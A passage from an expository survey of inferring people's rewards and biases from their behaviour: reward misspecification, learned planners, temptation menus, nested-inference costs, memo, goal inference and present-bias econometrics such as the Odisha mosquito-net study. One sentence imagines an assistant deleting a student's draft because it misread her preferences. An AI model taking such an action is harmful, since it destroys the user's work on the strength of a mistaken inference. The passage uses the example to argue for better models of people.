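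Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that a slightly wrong model of human behavior can in theory lead to badly wrong inferences about rewards, though their results in practice were more hopeful. They measured a model's error by its divergence from real behavior, which is zero when the two give every action the same probability. The theoretical result applies to continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any data and any model, they could construct a person whose behavior diverges from the model as little as one likes in every state, but whose inferred rewards have a squared error more than half the largest possible.

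The constructed person is very strange. If the data include a turn of 12.3 degrees, this person has an extra tendency, under some rewards, to turn the wheel by almost exactly 12.3 degrees. Hong and colleagues think real people are unlikely to behave this way. They prove a better result for agents that satisfy a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if an action loses appeal as some reward rises, it must not become appealing again as the reward rises further. In that case,

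average squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

where a larger c means that the action probabilities respond more sharply to the rewards.

A better model then gives a tighter guarantee, but c can be very small when choices are nearly certain. With α = 1, a softmax agent that picks the better of two options 99% of the time values it 4.6 units more than the other, while one that picks it 99.9% of the time values it 6.9 units more. An error of 0.9 percentage points in the predicted behavior can therefore increase the inferred difference by half.

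The bound for short-sighted agents can also be so loose that it guarantees almost nothing. With five actions and rewards of at most 1, the bound on the divergence is 900 if the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and the person's real one is 0.9.

The experiments were more reassuring. In small grid worlds with simulated agents that discounted too steeply or underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred rewards. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. As they moved their model in stages from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the inferred position of the landing pad became steadily more accurate. But each stage moved the model directly towards the players' real behavior. Researchers who add one bias at a time have no such guide and may add the wrong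 bias. Hong and colleagues also assumed that the right model would identify a single reward function, so their results don't cover cases like Nina and Omar.

### How a bias can reveal more

A bias can also be useful to an observer who models it correctly. In the earlier example with k = 1, if someone walks straight to the café and never feels tempted, the observer learns only that the café has a higher total utility than a donut. From Alice's change of course, the observer learns that the difference is between 7.5 and 10.8.

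Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same effect in simulations. In one, a driver merges into traffic while an observer infers which of four reward functions the driver has. A driver who plans seven steps ahead behaves much the same under all four, so the observer gives the correct one a probability of about 25%, no better than chance. When the driver plans only three steps ahead, the probability is about 50%. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed tries to overtake by leaving the road, while one who cares less merges normally.

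They also tested eight kinds of irrationality on 20 small random MDPs, with 64 possible reward functions in each. Given 30 recorded steps, seven of the eight, at their best settings, were more informative about the reward than perfect planning. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses. However, the perfect planner makes no errors at all, so its choices show which action is best but not by how much. Softmax noise was one of the seven, and the 2016 program already includes it. Adding discounting or myopia to a noisy agent might therefore help less than these results suggest.

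Ignoring a bias made the inferences much worse. When the observer treated a biased agent as noisy, the inferences were sometimes worse than if the observer had kept the prior and ignored the behavior. An approximate model of the bias often did much better. Assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength usually beat assuming noise, and so did confusing two forms of short-sightedness. This suggests that including hyperbolic discounting may help a lot even when the observer has only a rough idea of k. But Chan and colleagues wrote both the agents and the models of them, so they could be sure of getting the kind of bias right, which nobody can be with real people.

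### Learning the bias from examples

If researchers can't list every bias, they might let a machine learn how people plan. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who knows only about hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. An assistant acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

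The experiments used small maps with rewards and penalties in various places, where a move did not always take the agent where it intended to go. The simulated agents included naive and sophisticated discounters, a myopic agent, and agents that were overconfident or underconfident about where a move would take them. A neural network designed to imitate planning had to learn how each agent planned.

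Because of Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem, Shah and colleagues had to assume that an agent plans the same way on similar maps. They tried two ways of resolving the ambiguity that remained between the agent's rewards and its planning. One method started with maps where the rewards were known. A neural network learned to plan as the agent did on those maps, and the researchers then adjusted the rewards on new maps until the network reproduced the agent's behavior. The other method used no known rewards, and learned the planner and the rewards together while keeping the planner close to optimal. Without that restriction, the method could have modeled the agent as planning perfectly to get as little reward as possible.

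Learning the planner could be better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned so inaccurately that its errors outweighed the benefit of learning. An exact planner with slightly wrong assumptions did better overall.

That was a limitation of the 2019 networks. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly perfect scores on the same maps for all six kinds of agent, with and without added noise. Its network is trained on many examples of behavior paired with the true rewards, and learns to predict rewards directly from behavior without modeling planning.

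They also tested it on a simulated robot arm. In one set of tests, the arm reached for the wrong place, which in the most extreme case was the mirror image of its target. The network still inferred the rewards accurately, because the errors followed a rule it could learn to reverse. In effect, the known rewards solve the problem of the reversed Fred. In a harder task, the arm was supposed to pick up an object and put it somewhere, but in the demonstrations it only reached towards the goal. A robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true rewards.

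The method needs a lot of data. Schwarzer and colleagues usually trained it on 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states whose rewards were known. In one version of the pick-up task with misleading demonstrations, cutting the training data to 80 tasks with 100 of these states each lowered the score from 0.78 to 0.02.

The approach also needs the true rewards for behavior similar to what it will later interpret. A simulator can supply them for a robot arm. For Fred, someone would have to assemble records of many smokers whose real values were already known, and determining those values would require the same assumptions as before. The approach is much more promising for tasks like landing a spacecraft between two flags, where nobody disputes the goal.

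### Choices that tell an observer more

Another approach is to look for more informative choices. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an emergency doctor should treat a patient for a heart attack. If the tests are conclusive, every competent doctor makes the same decision. Only decisions made when the tests are unclear reveal how a doctor weighs the two possible mistakes. A doctor whose threshold for treatment is a 10% chance of a heart attack must consider a missed attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

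To find this threshold, the observer needs cases close to it. If p is the density of cases around the threshold, then an observer who wants to come within ε of it, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, needs at most about

ln(2/δ)/(p × ε)

decisions. For example, if cases are spread evenly over all probabilities, 74 decisions are enough to find the threshold to within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

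The result also holds for some imperfect doctors, such as one who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate but makes the best use of them. If the observer knows this, the same formula applies, using the risks implied by those two measurements. If the observer doesn't know which measurements the doctor uses, the method can still work under further technical conditions, but halving the error may then take four times as many decisions.

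The same idea could help with Beth. With the earlier numbers, she takes the short road if the chance that the donut shop is open is below about 32%. If the café's delayed utility were 19 instead of 20, she would switch at about 34%. An observer who knew her k could therefore work out the utility from the probability at which she switched, whereas her detour alone is consistent with any utility from 18.8 to 20.8.

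However, Laidlaw and Russell assume that the decision maker judges the odds correctly, given the information used. A doctor who considers a missed attack only four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment should start treating when the risk of an attack reaches 20%. If she misjudges a 10% risk as 20%, she will start at 10%, like the doctor who considers a missed attack nine times as bad, so her values and her bias are as hard to separate as Fred's.

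Recent work on people who supervise AI systems suggests that interventions can sometimes help identify biased beliefs. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that, under one kind of fixed bias, biased and unbiased users in different environments can be impossible to tell apart by their actions, however long they are observed. For confirmation bias, which depends on what the user already believes, a block of trials with no reward makes the bias identifiable again, but such interventions can fail for the fixed bias.

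For temptation, Milli recommends asking people about menus. She uses an economic model by Gul and Pesendorfer in which every dish x has a commitment utility, c(x), and a temptation utility, t(x). At the restaurant, a person orders the dish with the highest c + t. At home, the same person chooses between menus, and values a menu at

highest (c + t) on the menu − highest t on the menu

Tempting dishes therefore make a menu worse, even if the person would manage to resist them. A small example compares a dieter with someone who simply likes cake:

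| | Dieter | Cake lover |
|---|---|---|
| Salad: c, t | 5, 0 | 5, 0 |
| Cake: c, t | 2, 4 | 6, 0 |
| Order when both are available | Cake (6 against 5) | Cake (6 against 5) |
| Value of a salad-only menu | 5 | 5 |
| Value of a cake-only menu | 2 | 6 |
| Value of a menu with both | 2 | 6 |

Both people order cake, and the total is the same for both. Milli proves that for any record of orders, there is a second person with exactly the opposite commitment preferences who would have ordered the same things. Asking the dieter and the cake lover at home which menu they want tells them apart, because the dieter prefers the salad-only menu and the cake lover prefers one that includes cake.

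The number of questions also stays manageable. Ten dishes can form 1,023 different menus, but a menu's value depends only on the dish the person would order and the most tempting dish, so the menus can have at most 55 different values. For n dishes, the number of questions Milli's procedure needs to recover the whole ranking grows as n² log n, or as n log n if an approximate ranking is enough. Both question counts assume that people answer without error.

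The method tries to learn the preferences people have at home, so it assumes that their long-run preferences are the ones that count. It also requires people to foresee their own temptation. Beth, who foresees it, would ask for the salad-only menu. Alice expects to order salad anyway, so she would see no reason to avoid a menu with cake on it, and her answers would match those of someone who never feels tempted. An observer who also saw her order cake that evening would know that she does feel tempted.

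## Computing the inversion in larger problems

Better questions make a person's answers more informative, but interpreting those answers takes no less computation. The observer still has to work out how likely each candidate agent would be to act as the person did. This is easy on a map of a few dozen squares, but most real problems have far too many possibilities to check, so the observer needs ways to reduce the computation.

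### Where the work comes from

The functions `choose` and `worth` repeat many of the same evaluations. To evaluate a move, `worth` runs `choose` on the next state, which evaluates every move available there. Then `worth` evaluates those moves again to average over them. With three possible moves, each extra step multiplies the work by about six. The agent on the line of whole numbers, which moves four times, needs 777 calls to `worth` to make its first choice. If it moved ten times, it would need about 36 million.

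Nearly all of these calls are duplicates, because many routes lead to the same place. Stepping right and then left, for instance, has the same result as staying put twice. Memoization avoids the repeated work by storing each result and looking it up the next time. The first choice then takes 48 calculations with four moves and 300 with ten. In general, the number of stored values is at most the number of states times actions times steps.

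Hyperbolic discounting makes this table larger, because the value of an action also depends on the delay d. On a map with 49 squares, four possible moves and ten steps, an agent that doesn't discount needs at most 1,960 values. A naive discounter also needs at most 1,960 for its first choice. But d goes back to 0 whenever the agent takes a real step, so explaining all ten choices takes up to 10,780 values. A sophisticated agent needs all 10,780 before it takes its first step, because it has to predict what each later self will do.

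An uncertain agent takes much more computation to model, because the table needs an entry for every belief the agent might come to hold. Suppose the map has five restaurants, and a diner can tell whether one is open only by walking up to it. For each restaurant, the diner knows that it is open, knows that it is closed, or doesn't know, which makes 3⁵, or 243, possible beliefs for each square. If looking is unreliable, as with the dark windows of the noodle shop, the diner's belief depends on how many times they have seen dark and lit windows at each restaurant. With up to ten looks in total, there are 184,756 possible combinations of these counts.

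All of this computation simulates only one agent. The observer has to repeat it for every candidate θ, since changing the utilities or k changes nearly every value in the table. Suppose an observer wants to infer the immediate and delayed utilities of three restaurants and allows ten values for each, which gives a million utility functions. With five values of α, five of k, and both naive and sophisticated versions, there are 50 million candidate agents. At 10,780 values per agent and a million values per second, the computation takes about six days. If the observer also considers ten starting beliefs about whether the noodle shop is open, it takes about six months.

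The 2016 program avoided this by using small maps and coarse grids of parameter values. Most inverse reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, as Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. It has to solve the whole planning problem for every candidate goal or reward function, which is too slow for an assistant that needs to understand someone while they are still acting.

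### Sampling inside sampling

A program can try some combinations at random, rather than checking all of them, and give more weight to those that fit the observed behavior. This works well for a single inference but causes trouble in nested inference, where the observer samples candidate agents and each candidate samples its own options.

Tom's choice of restaurant shows why. With α = 1, he should choose the French restaurant 89% of the time. Suppose his `Infer` draws two restaurants at random and then picks between them in proportion to their weights. It draws the Italian restaurant twice a quarter of the time and the French one twice another quarter of the time, and in both cases Tom has to go to the restaurant it drew. His preferences affect the choice only in the remaining half, so he chooses French 70% of the time. With ten draws, he chooses it 87% of the time.

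The observer's conclusions are then wrong too. In the earlier example, seeing Tom go to the Italian restaurant raised to 88% the probability that he values a spectacular meal at 30 rather than 8. If the simulated Tom draws only two restaurants, the observer gets 68% instead. Running the outer inference for longer doesn't correct the error, because the answer just gets closer to 68%.

The bias arises because `Infer` divides by the total weight of the options, which the program estimates only roughly. Errors in the estimate don't cancel out after division. For example, if the true total is 2 and the estimate is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the estimate is right on average, but dividing 1 by it gives an average of 0.67 instead of 0.5.

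Rainforth (2018), in *Nesting Probabilistic Programs*, found this error in Anglican, a probabilistic programming language similar to WebPPL. When one inference sampled from another, Anglican in effect used two inner samples, however long the whole program ran. On a small test problem, its answer was close to the one it would have given without the inner inference's data. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) states the general requirement that the work in each inner inference must keep growing as the program calls it more often, and reports that the systems of the time did not meet it. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (2018) leaves nesting out of the language it teaches.

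Increasing the inner samples removes the bias in the end, but the computation becomes very slow. If D is the number of levels of nesting and T the total number of samples, divided between the levels in the best way, the typical error shrinks in proportion to

T^(−1/(D + 2))

Making an answer ten times as accurate takes 100 times as many samples without nesting, 1,000 times as many with one level of nesting, and 10,000 times as many with two. An agent that plans ten steps ahead by calling `choose` inside `choose` has about ten levels of nesting. If every level used sampling, the same improvement would take about a trillion times as many samples.

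Rainforth proposes increasing the number of inner samples with the square root of the number of outer samples so far. After 10,000 outer samples, each new inner inference would use 100. In his test, this corrected the error. For a given amount of computing, its bias is at most twice that of a method given its total budget in advance. The schedule doesn't make deep nesting scale any better.

He also notes that the problem disappears if the inner inference can produce exact samples, or if it has only a finite number of possible inputs, since the program can then handle each input separately. An observer who enumerates every option on a small grid therefore avoids the problem.

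Some programs avoid nested estimates by changing what the agent does. *Nested Reasoning About Autonomous Agents Using Probabilistic Programs* (Seaman, van de Meent and Wingate, 2018) models a chase through a map of Bremen. The chaser imagines where the runner might go, and the imagined runner imagines where the chaser might go. The program weights each combination of paths by exp(α × the time the runner is in view), then averages the weights for each of the chaser's paths.

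Averaging after taking the exponential keeps the computation simple, but the same mistake let Tom choose how good his meal would be in the faulty program. Suppose one path is certain to keep the runner in view for two moments, and another has a 20% chance of ten moments and otherwise none. Both average two moments. With α = 1, this rule gives the gamble almost 600 times the weight of the certain path. An observer who used the rule to interpret a real chaser would treat ordinary caution as strong evidence about what the chaser wanted.

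### Planners that search only part of the way

People rarely work out a whole plan before they start acting. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues modeled the agent as planning only part of the way ahead, too, which made it more realistic and meant the observer needed much less computation.

The agent looks for a route by A* search, a standard method that explores the most promising states first, judging each by the cost of getting there plus a rough estimate of the remaining distance. Its search is limited because it sometimes explores a less promising state by chance and stops after a random number of states. It then follows the partial plan it has found and searches again only when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

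The searching agent can be short-sighted in a different way from the reward-myopic agent, which has no reason to move towards a gem beyond its limit C_g. The searching agent uses its rough guess to head towards such a gem, but the guess doesn't account for locked doors, so the agent may use its only key on the wrong door.

The observer keeps a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. After each step the agent takes, the observer gives more weight to the hypotheses whose plans match what the agent did. It extends a plan only when the agent reaches its end, and occasionally replaces unlikely hypotheses with copies of more likely ones. Since the agent's search is a random procedure, running it once gives an exact sample of what such an agent might plan, which avoids the bias from nested sampling.

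Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the method on four problems. The largest was a simulated attack on up to ten computer servers. They compared the method with a Bayesian form of inverse reinforcement learning that assumes softmax noise. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the agent's actions, and how long it took per step.

| Problem | Possible goals | States | Correct: search model | Correct: softmax model | Seconds per step: search model | Seconds per step: softmax model |
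|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 67% | 92% | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | about 10⁵ | 74% | 33% | 0.9 | 154 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | about 10⁵ | 91% | 56% | 4.2 | 64 |
| Attack on servers | 20 | about 10³⁰ | 87% | 5% | 28 | 1,069 |

The search model saves a lot of computation, and the last problem has far too many states for any table. But the accuracy figures overstate its advantage. The softmax method's scores of 33% with three goals and 5% with twenty are what guessing would give. It scored so low because it hadn't finished planning after 250,000 updates, so these results don't show that its assumptions about people were wrong. When the researchers gave it the agents' actual paths in advance, which no observer could have in practice, it could concentrate its planning on the states that mattered, and it beat the search model on all four problems.

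Comparisons with people are better evidence for the search model. Eight subjects watched agents look for gems, and the model's inferences correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the softmax method, even though the softmax method was given the paths in advance. In one case the agent turned back to fetch a key it had passed. The softmax method attributed this mostly to the agent undoing its own slips, while people inferred that the agent wanted a gem behind another door. The search model also identified the goals of five people who played the games, in 79% of cases for the gem game and 73% for the word game.

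### Mistakes at three levels

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, extended this agent to make two more kinds of mistake. It could carry out the wrong action, such as dropping a block in the wrong place, or briefly mistake its goal for a similar one, as when someone who wants to spell "pear" stacks the letters as "paer".

In a test of the model, two groups of people judged what an agent was trying to do, one from 16 scenes with gems and the other from 10 of 16 scenes with blocks. After a few people who failed the checks were excluded, one group had 18 people and the other had 27. In one scene, the agent needs three keys to reach a red gem but uses its first key too early and shuts itself out. As soon as it unlocked the door, people recognized that it wanted the red gem, although they could see that it would fail. The softmax model's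 inference shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach.

The softmax observer made a similar mistake about Fred. With "paer", it favored "reap" because reaching "reap" takes fewer moves than reaching "pear".

The full model's inferences correlated with people's judgments at 0.87 for the gems and 0.86 for the words. The researchers chose each model's settings to maximize this correlation, but the full model also did better across most of the other settings they tried. But simpler models matched people slightly better when the agent's only mistakes were wrong actions, and the softmax model did surprisingly well on planning mistakes with the blocks. The researchers suggest that those planning mistakes took only one or two moves to correct, so they resembled slips.

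People could infer the goal without being able to say what had gone wrong. When asked about their last two scenes, 81% noticed a mistake with the gems and 70% with the blocks. With the blocks, they correctly identified wrong actions only 20% of the time. An observer may therefore need a detailed model of errors to match people's judgments, even if those people couldn't describe the errors.

### Inferring how hard someone thought

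Both of these models assume a typical amount of planning. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) inferred the amount for each agent or group of agents. In their motivating example, someone prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find, but goes to the blue one when the route to the orange one is harder to work out. The best route to each star is still the same length, so softmax noise can't explain the change, but a limited search can.

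Adding a parameter normally multiplies the number of planning runs. Jacob and colleagues avoid this for the planning budget by using planners that improve their answer step by step and can stop at any time. To consider every budget from 1 to 20, the observer runs the planner once to step 20 and records what the agent would have done if it had stopped at each earlier step. The budget therefore adds almost no computation, though the other parameters still need their own runs.

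They first simulated agents with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 in a maze with five exits, each with its own reward. The method recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a softmax model and 16% for a model that always assumed a budget of 20. Since the inferred budgets were so accurate, the researchers attribute the remaining errors to the inferred rewards. The rewards were therefore harder to infer than the budgets, even with the correct model of the agents' planning.

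The advantage was much smaller with real people. In a game where one player describes a color and another picks it out, knowing the budget hardly changed how well the model identified the color. In chess, the method predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% or less for the best existing way of modeling differences between players.

The inferred chess budgets were higher for stronger players, for games against stronger opponents and for games with more time per move, as one would expect if they measure how much a player thinks. But every player in the model wants to win, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method can distinguish a player's values from the limits on their thinking.

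### A faster language

Another approach is to still enumerate everything, but much faster. Chandra and colleagues designed memo, the language that rejects impossible agents, with speed in mind. Researchers had complained that models of people reasoning about one another could take weeks to write and days to run, according to MIT's *memo Helps Researchers Model How Minds Think About Other Minds*.

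A memo program becomes operations on large tables of numbers. Each cell in a table is independent of the others, so a graphics processor can compute many at once. Memo's developers report on PyPI that some models have run 3,000 times faster or more. A 3,000-fold speedup would cut the six-day computation above to about three minutes. The developers also report that a POMDP planner written in 15 lines of memo is as fast as 200 lines of code optimized by hand.

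Each added parameter with ten values multiplies the work by ten, so three would cancel out a thousandfold speedup and a fourth would make the computation slower than it was originally. Memo can also calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the fit, so a researcher can start from one candidate agent and improve it gradually instead of trying all 50 million. But this search finds only one agent that fits well. If indifference and naivety explain a record about equally well, the researcher might find one and miss the other.

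Because memo enumerates possibilities, it has none of the bias of nested sampling, but it can handle only a finite number of them. On its GitHub page, the developers suggest dividing a continuous quantity into fine steps, or cutting an infinite list of hypotheses down to the simplest million. For hypotheses that can't be cut down this way, they recommend WebPPL or Gen, the language Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used.

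WebPPL is a doubtful choice for new work, however, because nobody actively maintains it. Evans and colleagues warn in their textbook's README that rebuilding the book's frozen version will probably require an old version of Node, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. Teaching material is also moving to memo. The new version of ProbLang, a textbook that originally used WebPPL, has an appendix by Hawkins, *Probabilities & Bayes rule (in memo)*, that introduces Bayesian reasoning in that language.

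### Letting a language model build the agent

Even with fast computation, someone has to decide what the agent model contains. *AutoToM* (2025) automates this decision with a system that uses a language model. Given a story and a question about a character, the system proposes which mental variables and which moments in the story are relevant. For example, a question about what a character wants may need only goals and actions, while a question about why she looked in the wrong drawer also needs her beliefs. The system then runs Bayesian inverse planning with the proposed agent model, evaluates the result, and adjusts the agent model if necessary.

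The system is much more flexible than a program with a fixed list of parameters. Nobody has to define the possible goals or beliefs in advance, and the system keeps the model small by including only what is needed to answer the question.

But *AutoToM* aims for a model that gives a confident answer, and Fred's softmax observer was very confident and still wrong. A system that stopped adding variables once it was confident would stop at that wrong answer. To avoid this, it would have to include temptation from the start, or have some reason to keep adding variables even when its answer fits the data so well.

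*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model more narrowly, to translate an English claim about what someone believes into a logical formula. A separate Bayesian model of the person, whose planning assumptions a researcher can inspect, then computes how probable the formula is. Ying and colleagues restrict the translation to a fixed grammar so that the Bayesian model can check every formula the language model produces.

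A language model that writes whole agent programs could easily make the same mistakes as human programmers, such as letting Zoe decide where Ali goes. Memo's checks would catch some of these mistakes, but they wouldn't detect that a program had left out one of the agent's biases.

### What it would take to include Alice

These systems differ a great deal in what they infer, and none of them has time inconsistency built in:

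| System | What it infers | Time inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Seaman and colleagues | Where an opponent is likely to go | None |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | One of 3 to 20 goals | None |
| Alanqary and colleagues | One of 3 or 5 goals, despite mistakes | None |
| Jacob and colleagues | Graded rewards and a planning budget in the maze; only the budget in chess | None |
| memo | Anything the programmer defines over a finite set, including graded utilities | Only if the programmer adds it |
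| *AutoToM* | Whichever mental variables suit the question | Not built in |
| Ying and colleagues | Goals and beliefs | None |

A list of goals is much easier to search than a space of utilities. The attack on the servers had 10³⁰ states but only 20 goals, while the small example with three restaurants had 49 squares and a million utility functions. But an observer who infers only goals would have to conclude either that Alice wants the café or that she wants a donut. Whether she gives in depends on how much more she values the café, which a goal doesn't specify.

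Alice seems easiest to add in memo. As in WebPPL, modeling her requires only one more argument, the delay d, which has a finite number of values on a map with a deadline. The drawback is the larger table described above.

Adding Alice to the search-based model would be harder, because that agent follows its plan until the plan runs out. If Alice's partial plan reached beyond the donut shop, she would walk past it, like the resolute agent who goes to the gym as intended. To give in, she has to reconsider at every step, with d reset to 0. The observer would then need a new search for each step under each hypothesis, losing much of the computation saved by reusing plans. It still wouldn't have to build a table of every state, since it would search only from places Alice actually reached.

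Beth is a worse fit. Before her first step, she has to predict what she would do beside the donut shop, which depends on what she would do after that, and so on to the end of the walk. A search that stops partway can't produce this prediction. A programmer could let her foresee only the temptations within reach of her search, but she would then miss more distant ones and sometimes set out on the short road, as Alice does.

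## Models of biased planning fitted to real behaviour

Beth has to foresee every later choice before she sets out, but this takes little computation when there are only three or four decisions. Economists have fitted models of agents like Alice and Beth to people's choices in real problems of about that size, such as whether to buy a mosquito net and keep it treated with insecticide. These dynamic discrete choice models invert a noisy planner, much as the 2016 program does. But the planners are real people, so nobody knows in advance what they value or how they discount.

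### Telling impatience from dislike

Suppose a health worker offers to treat each household's net. Accepting has a utility of u today, which covers the price and the bother, and brings a benefit of V in the next period. With quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the benefit gets a weight of βδ. Under softmax choice with α = 1,

log(share who accept ÷ share who refuse) = u + βδV

If V = 2 and half the households accept, the left side is 0. This fits u = −1 with βδ = 0.5. It also fits u = −2 with βδ = 1, where households care a lot about the future but find the treatment a nuisance, and u = −0.2 with βδ = 0.1, where they hardly mind the treatment but care little about the future.

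Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that the same thing happens in general. For any values of β and δ, exactly one set of utilities reproduces people's choice probabilities perfectly, even if the researcher has fixed the utility of one option, such as doing nothing, in advance. *Identifying the discount factor* (2020) points out that, without some further restriction, choice data can't show that such a model is wrong.

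Economists often add an exclusion restriction, the assumption that some variable changes people's prospects without changing how much they like or dislike acting today. Beliefs about nets might be such a variable. Suppose a second group of households thinks the treatment does twice as much good, so that V = 4, but finds it no more or less of a nuisance than the first group does. If 73% of the second group accept, the left side is 1, and only u = −1 with βδ = 0.5 fits both groups. With βδ = 1, 88% of the second group would have accepted, and with βδ = 0.1, 55% would have.

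The restriction is an assumption that can fail. Households that already sleep under nets might both trust them more and mind the treatment less. The researcher would then attribute some of this weaker dislike to patience and overestimate βδ.

A decision between now and the next period depends only on the product βδ, so separating β from δ requires another choice, such as whether to buy a net. When buying, the household has to consider whether it will treat the net in six months to benefit over the following six months. Viewed from today, that later benefit has a weight of δ relative to the cost of treatment, but when the time comes to treat the net, the weight will be βδ.

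*Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models* (Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi, 2025) shows that this is enough for a sophisticated household. Such a household expects its later self to use βδ, which the researcher already knows, so δ is the only unknown discounting parameter. A naive household expects to use δ later, so δ affects both its forecast and its valuation. The researcher can then generally find only a range for δ, unless naive households have the same δ as the others. *Identification of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting Using a Terminating Action* (Wang, Weiergraeber and Xiao, 2023) gets results for both types by using an action that permanently ends the problem. Its method doesn't require fixing the utility of any option in advance, but it assumes that utilities stay the same over time.

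### A disputed proof

Fang and Wang (2015), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, were among the first to use exclusion restrictions in this way. They studied how much present bias and naivety affect women's decisions about whether to have a mammogram. Their agents could be naive, sophisticated or anywhere in between.

Fang and Wang counted equations to show that data could reveal the model's parameters. Each exclusion restriction adds an equation without adding an unknown. They concluded that, with enough restrictions, almost every data set the model could generate fits only one set of parameters.

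Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on “Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting”*, showed that having more equations than unknowns does not guarantee a unique solution. In one of their examples, three measurements each equal the sum of the same two unknowns. The second and third equations add no information, so if every measurement is 5, the unknowns could be 1 and 4, or 2 and 3.

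A claim about "almost every" point on a page can leave out a line drawn across it. In the example, the model can only produce data in which all three measurements are equal, and such data lie on a single line through the space of possible measurements. Fang and Wang's claim is true, but it likewise leaves out all the data their own model could produce.

Fang and Wang's proof is flawed, but Abbring and Daljord think the model may still be identified. In their work with Iskhakov on sophisticated agents, they found that two exclusion restrictions usually narrow β and δ down to a finite number of pairs.

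Real samples may still be too small to estimate β and δ separately. In simulations, Abbring and colleagues could estimate the product βδ precisely, but not each parameter on its own. For example, a person with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9 and a person with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.75 both have βδ = 0.45. They would make the same trade-offs between now and the next period, but would compare two future dates differently.

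They describe the same difficulty in data on margarine purchases, where the price of a rival brand serves as the exclusion restriction. A rival's price doesn't affect how much a shopper enjoys today's margarine, but it helps predict future prices, which matter to a shopper who tends to stick with a brand. An earlier analysis of the data, which did not model present bias, estimated a weekly δ of 0.41, which would give a purchase four weeks away less than 3% of the weight of one today. The 2025 version omits the estimates with present bias because its authors can no longer access the data.

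Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for preference reversals more directly, by testing whether people are willing to restrict their own future options. The mosquito net study included such a test.

### Mosquito nets in Odisha

In 2007 a micro-lender in rural Odisha, India, offered its clients insecticide-treated nets on credit. A single net cost 173 rupees, when a day's farm work paid about 50. The insecticide needed renewing after about six months, and survey staff came back twice to retreat the nets for 15 rupees each time. Clients could instead choose a commitment contract that included the net and both retreatments for 203 rupees.

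Before the offer, interviewers asked people to hold up between zero and ten fingers to show how likely they were to catch malaria with and without a net. About three quarters thought malaria was certain without a net, and a similar share thought a treated net removed the risk. On average, they expected malaria in a working man to cost 2,919 rupees. Even so, only 287 of the 566 households bought a net. After six months, staff re-treated 36% of the nets on the ordinary contract and 92% of those on the commitment contract. After a year, they re-treated 19% and 84%, respectively.

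Mahajan and colleagues used the beliefs as their exclusion restriction and fitted a model with consistent, naive and sophisticated households. They estimated that 36% were consistent, 48% naive and 16% sophisticated. The six-month δ was close to 1. They estimated β at 0.06 (standard error 0.06) for naive households and 0.16 (standard error 0.07) for sophisticated ones. With β = 0.06, a certain loss of 2,330 rupees in the next period, the median expected cost of malaria, counts for about 140 rupees today, which is less than the price of a net.

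These households would be extremely present-biased. Mahajan and colleagues list estimates of β from other studies, including 0.83 to 0.90 for effort in laboratory experiments, 0.55 for gym attendance in an American city, 0.40 for low-paid American job seekers, and 0.365 for people at risk of hypertension in rural Punjab. The gap might be real, since the groups and decisions were so different, but features of the model could also have produced it.

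One is the quality of the survey answers. The estimate of β depends on how much more often people buy nets when they believe in them more strongly, and reporting errors hide some of that difference. If the survey in the earlier example put a quarter of each group into the other one, the researcher would see acceptance rates of 56% and 67% instead of 50% and 73%, and estimate βδ at about 0.25 instead of 0.5. The answers in Odisha bunched at zero, five and ten fingers, and most respondents were unfamiliar with probability.

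A shortage of cash could have a similar effect. In the model, households with more assets can value nets more, but a rupee spent in a bad month counts the same as one spent in a good month. A family that did not have 15 rupees to spare on the day of the visit might therefore appear to care little about the future.

The estimates also change a lot with the assumptions. When Mahajan and colleagues removed differences in taste between households from the model, the estimate of δ fell from about 1 to 0.03. When they let time-consistent households have their own δ, the estimate of β became higher for naive households (0.10) than for sophisticated ones (0.05), reversing the original order.

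The shares of the three types are less informative than they look. To keep the number of parameters small, the model derives all three from a single number, ψ:

consistent = ψ², naive = 2ψ(1 − ψ), sophisticated = (1 − ψ)²

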